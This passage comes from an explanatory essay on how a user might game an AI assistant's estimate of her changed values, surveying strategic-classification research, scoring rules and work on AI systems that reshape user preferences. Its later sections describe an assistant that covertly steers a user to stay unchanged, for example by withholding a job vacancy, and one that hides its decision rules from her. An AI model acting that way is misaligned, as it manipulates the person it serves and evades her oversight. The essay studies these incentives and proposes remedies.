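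Forgetting is the easiest thing to fake, because Ana only has to say that she doesn't remember, whereas to fake a memory she must supply a detail that the assistant has withheld. A test that asks her to pick the true account from a pair, for each of 50 events, could catch a clumsy attempt. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 15 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time. A score that low suggests that she recognised the true accounts and avoided them. However, she can escape detection by tossing a coin for each answer.

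People adapt to an AI even when they don't know what it measures. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, in which people described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them. In one study the difference was 0.44 standard deviations, and it arose partly because people assumed AI values analysis over intuition. If Ana answered casually at 30 but knew at 50 that the assistant was assessing her, she might appear to have become more analytical even if she didn't mean to deceive anyone.

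Her ordinary behaviour may contain the same kind of distortion. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) includes a survey of people who had taken part in an experiment with a music player. Nearly half reported adapting their behaviour to influence recommendation systems. Some ignored things they liked so that the system would not show them too many. An assistant that inferred these people's tastes from their clicks would miss some of the tastes they had kept.

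### Publishing a rule that people can game

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change his features before Jury applies it. Jury wants its verdict to match what Contestant was like before the changes, while Contestant wants to be accepted and to spend as little as possible. For example, a school might admit children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads to get their child admitted.

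Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by getting in and will change his features only if the effort counts for less than 2 on the same scale. If every possible change takes less effort than that, any rule that accepts someone ends up accepting everyone, and Jury can't tell people apart. The assistant is in nearly the same position when Ana can feign forgetting. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) assumes that making one's own result worse never takes any effort, which is realistic for a memory test that Ana wants to fail.

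When faking is moderately hard, Jury can raise the threshold for qualifying. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified, but Jury requires 52 because people may game their scores. People at 50 and 51 must then make an extra effort to get what they already deserved. Similarly, if the assistant released people from old commitments only after 52 points of change instead of 50, a woman who had really changed by 50 points would have to exaggerate to be released.

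In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold prefer easy but risky manipulation to real improvement, which is harder but certain to work. The assistant should therefore check borderline cases most carefully. It could also avoid a threshold by gradually giving an old instruction less weight as connectedness falls. A small lie would then change the outcome only slightly, but everyone would have a reason to lie, not just people in borderline cases.

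### Why less weight can give a better estimate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker can learn more from such data by committing to use it less. In their model, a person's observed behaviour is

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is what the person would do naturally, γ is their ability to game the data, m is how easy the data is to manipulate, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives the data. The decision-maker wants to estimate η. A larger β makes gaming more worthwhile, so x becomes a worse measure of η and a better measure of γ. Gaming ability can vary widely between people. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

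Suppose η and γ vary independently and by the same amount, and m = 1. The average squared error, with the variation in η as the unit, is then (1 − β)² + β⁴:

| Weight on the data, β | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0: ignore the data | 1.00 |
| 1: trust it as if nobody gamed it | 1.00 |
| 0.68: re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59: the best weight to commit to | 0.29 |

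Trusting the data completely is no better than ignoring it. Most of the improvement comes from expecting people to game the rule, and committing to an even lower weight adds a little more. A weight of 0.68 is the best fit to the data people produce in response to it, so lowering it slightly reduces gaming and barely worsens the fit.

The commitment is hard to keep because the data that comes in under a weight of 0.59 would justify a weight of 0.74. If the assistant used the higher weight, people would come to expect it and manipulate the data more.

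Giving Ana's answers less weight moves her estimate towards the average for people her age. If she has changed far more than most of them, her estimate would then be too high, even if she answered honestly. The assistant also can't work out the right weight from Ana's data alone, because it depends on how much users differ in their ability to manipulate the estimate.

### Faking a change and making one

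Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish gaming from real improvement. A student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and the teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks suitably can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

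If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would add as much. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that some scheme can encourage the desired effort exactly when no other mix of activities would do as well on every measure with less effort. In that case, a weighted sum of the measures is enough.

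The assistant should combine kinds of evidence that a real change would affect together. If Ana has stopped caring about patients who cannot pay, her answers, donations, reading and conversations with friends should all shift. To fake the change, she would have to alter each of these separately and keep doing so for as long as the assistant is watching.

Unlike the teacher, who wants students to learn, the assistant has no reason to want Ana to change. A rule that makes change too hard to fake gives her a reason to become a different person. She might drop her union friends and read only arguments against free clinics until she really doesn't care whether strangers get treatment.

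This isn't gaming as defined here, because the change in the evidence matches a change in her. She no longer has the old desire, whatever her reason for getting rid of it. Reporting high connectedness to punish her for her motive would make the estimate wrong. If it seems unfair that she can escape a commitment by arranging to stop believing in it, the problem is the rule that low connectedness cancels commitments. An assistant could leave the estimate alone and change that rule, for instance by disregarding changes she made in order to get the money.

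Pretending to change and really changing may be hard to tell apart in practice. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases in which the same action changes both the classifier's inputs and the outcome it is meant to predict. Ana might stop going to meetings to create a convincing record, then find after two years that she no longer misses them. Strandberg and colleagues' participants came to hold views they had been tricked into defending, so Ana may also come to believe what she pretends. Checking what she does after the decision would help. If she is back at union meetings a month after getting the money, she was probably pretending, although this evidence comes too late to affect the payment.

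### Testing the defences

What Ana wrote before she had anything to gain is better evidence than what she writes during the dispute. The assistant could compare her records from age 30 with those from age 48, two years before she asked for the money. This fails if she was already planning the request at 48. It also requires an archive that she can't alter, but people have good reasons for deleting things, such as letters from a former husband. If the assistant treated deletion as suspicious, honest people who deleted things for privacy would get a less favourable estimate. They might also stop recording their lives. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a similar concern that families may avoid public services they need if child-welfare systems use their history with those services to assess risk.

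**Costly signals.** The assistant could give more weight to actions that would require a large sacrifice from someone pretending to have changed. This works best when the same action requires little sacrifice from someone who really has. If Ana leaves the union, she loses little if she no longer cares about it, but she loses friendships and a cause if she still does. When a signal costs everyone the same, it mostly shows who can afford it. A wealthy woman could spend 5,000 on a convincing new life to recover 100,000, while a poorer woman who had truly changed might not have the 5,000.

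One defence is to keep the rule behind the estimate secret. Björkegren and colleagues tested secrecy by paying people if an app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23% on average, but only by about 8% for a method that took into account how hard it is to manipulate. Secrecy therefore helps, but a method designed to resist manipulation provides most of the same benefit without it. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ana could learn a lot by asking her assistant what it would do in imaginary cases. The assistant would also be hiding from Ana, the person it works for, how it decides what she may do with her money.

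**Scoring forecasts.** For the prospective estimate, the assistant could ask Ana how likely she is to keep each of her convictions until 70, then charge her according to the Brier score once the answers are known. If she believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part doesn't depend on her report, and the second is smallest when her report matches her belief (q = p), so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting honestly. If she believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.2, her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

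In the allocation example, the lie was worth about 11,000 to her. To cancel that gain, the penalty would have to be about 69,000 per full point of Brier score. But she would pay it at 70, and she lies because she cares little about herself at that age. If she discounts the penalty to a fifth of its value, it would have to be about five times as large.

The woman of 70 also has reasons to lie, because her answers decide the penalty. If she has lost a conviction she predicted she would keep, she can save money by claiming she still holds it. If saying she has changed would free her from an old instruction, she has a reason to say that instead. She could even avoid changing her mind so that her forecast proves right.

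**Limiting what the estimate controls.** If the assistant never let c go below 0.4, Ana's lie in the allocation example would gain her 8,929 instead of 20,833. But someone whose true connectedness was 0.2 would get 71,429 now instead of the 83,333 given by the formula. The assistant could go further and use the estimate only for advice. Ana would then have no reason to deceive it, but the estimate would no longer protect her later self from her.

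These defences work better together, especially old records of several kinds combined with a limit on what those records control. None of them stops a patient person who starts early and keeps her real views private.

### An assistant that prefers her not to change

The assistant can distort the estimate too, by changing Ana herself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of an AI that can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Many models of AI decisions use a Markov decision process, in which an AI in some state s takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can now change both kinds of state, with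 probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same event can therefore be good according to the person at one time and bad according to the same person later. If no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, the model alone does not determine what the AI should do.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates more of it +100. After three rounds the total is +100, so an AI that maximises Bob's rating at each moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have:

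| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them |
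| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Some influence pays immediately, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, treated as correct | Someone must choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing passes |

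Initial reward takes the organiser's values as fixed, so it seems the safest objective for Ana's instruction. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers, an AI with this objective will convert him back. It can also push someone away from the values it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him living as one, however miserable he becomes.

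Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD, under which an AI may act only in ways that every reachable version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Neither returning the clinic's money nor giving it away would pass, because the first fails by the organiser's standards and the second by the manager's. That leaves doing nothing, but it is unclear what that means when the assistant already controls the account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build cautious systems that may do too little or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

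An assistant that weights Ana's future welfare by connectedness has an objective that is not among the eight. With equal weights, the scores from the earlier example give her a connectedness of 0.69 to herself at 70 as a manager and 0.50 to herself at 70 as a nurse. Suppose that at 70 she would rate her life 10 as a manager and 12 as a nurse. After multiplying by connectedness, the assistant would value her future as a manager at 6.9 and her future as a nurse at 6.0. It would therefore do better by its own objective if it kept her where she is, although she would be happier as a nurse.

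It could do this without lying, for example by suggesting familiar friends and routines and never mentioning a vacancy in her home town. Ana might not notice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants moved their rankings closer to an AI's, but how they evaluated the AI did not detectably change, so high satisfaction ratings would not rule out such influence. The effect of decades of this influence is unknown. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the research on how people interact with computers comes from single sessions.

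The problem gets worse when a person works with one assistant for many years. For a simple class of cases with two reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will change a person if doing so allows a higher average real-time reward than leaving them alone. Planning over shorter periods removes some of the incentives to change people, but it can also cause the AI to overlook the long-term harms of its influence.

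Preventing change is not always wrong. Someone who has given up drinking may want an assistant that helps her remain the person who made that decision, and the 30-year-old organiser wanted something similar. In Ana's case, it depends on whether she asked for this help and can end it. An assistant that scores higher when she stays the same has an incentive to make the help hard to end.

A partial remedy is to fix the weight before the assistant compares its options, so that no action can raise it. If both futures had a weight of 0.6, the manager's would score 6.0 and the nurse's 7.2, and the assistant would no longer have an incentive to keep Ana from changing. But a common weight also removes the difference in connectedness from the calculation. The assistant can still tell Ana about that difference, preferably using an estimate from a separate system that gains nothing from her choice, and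 let her decide how much it matters.
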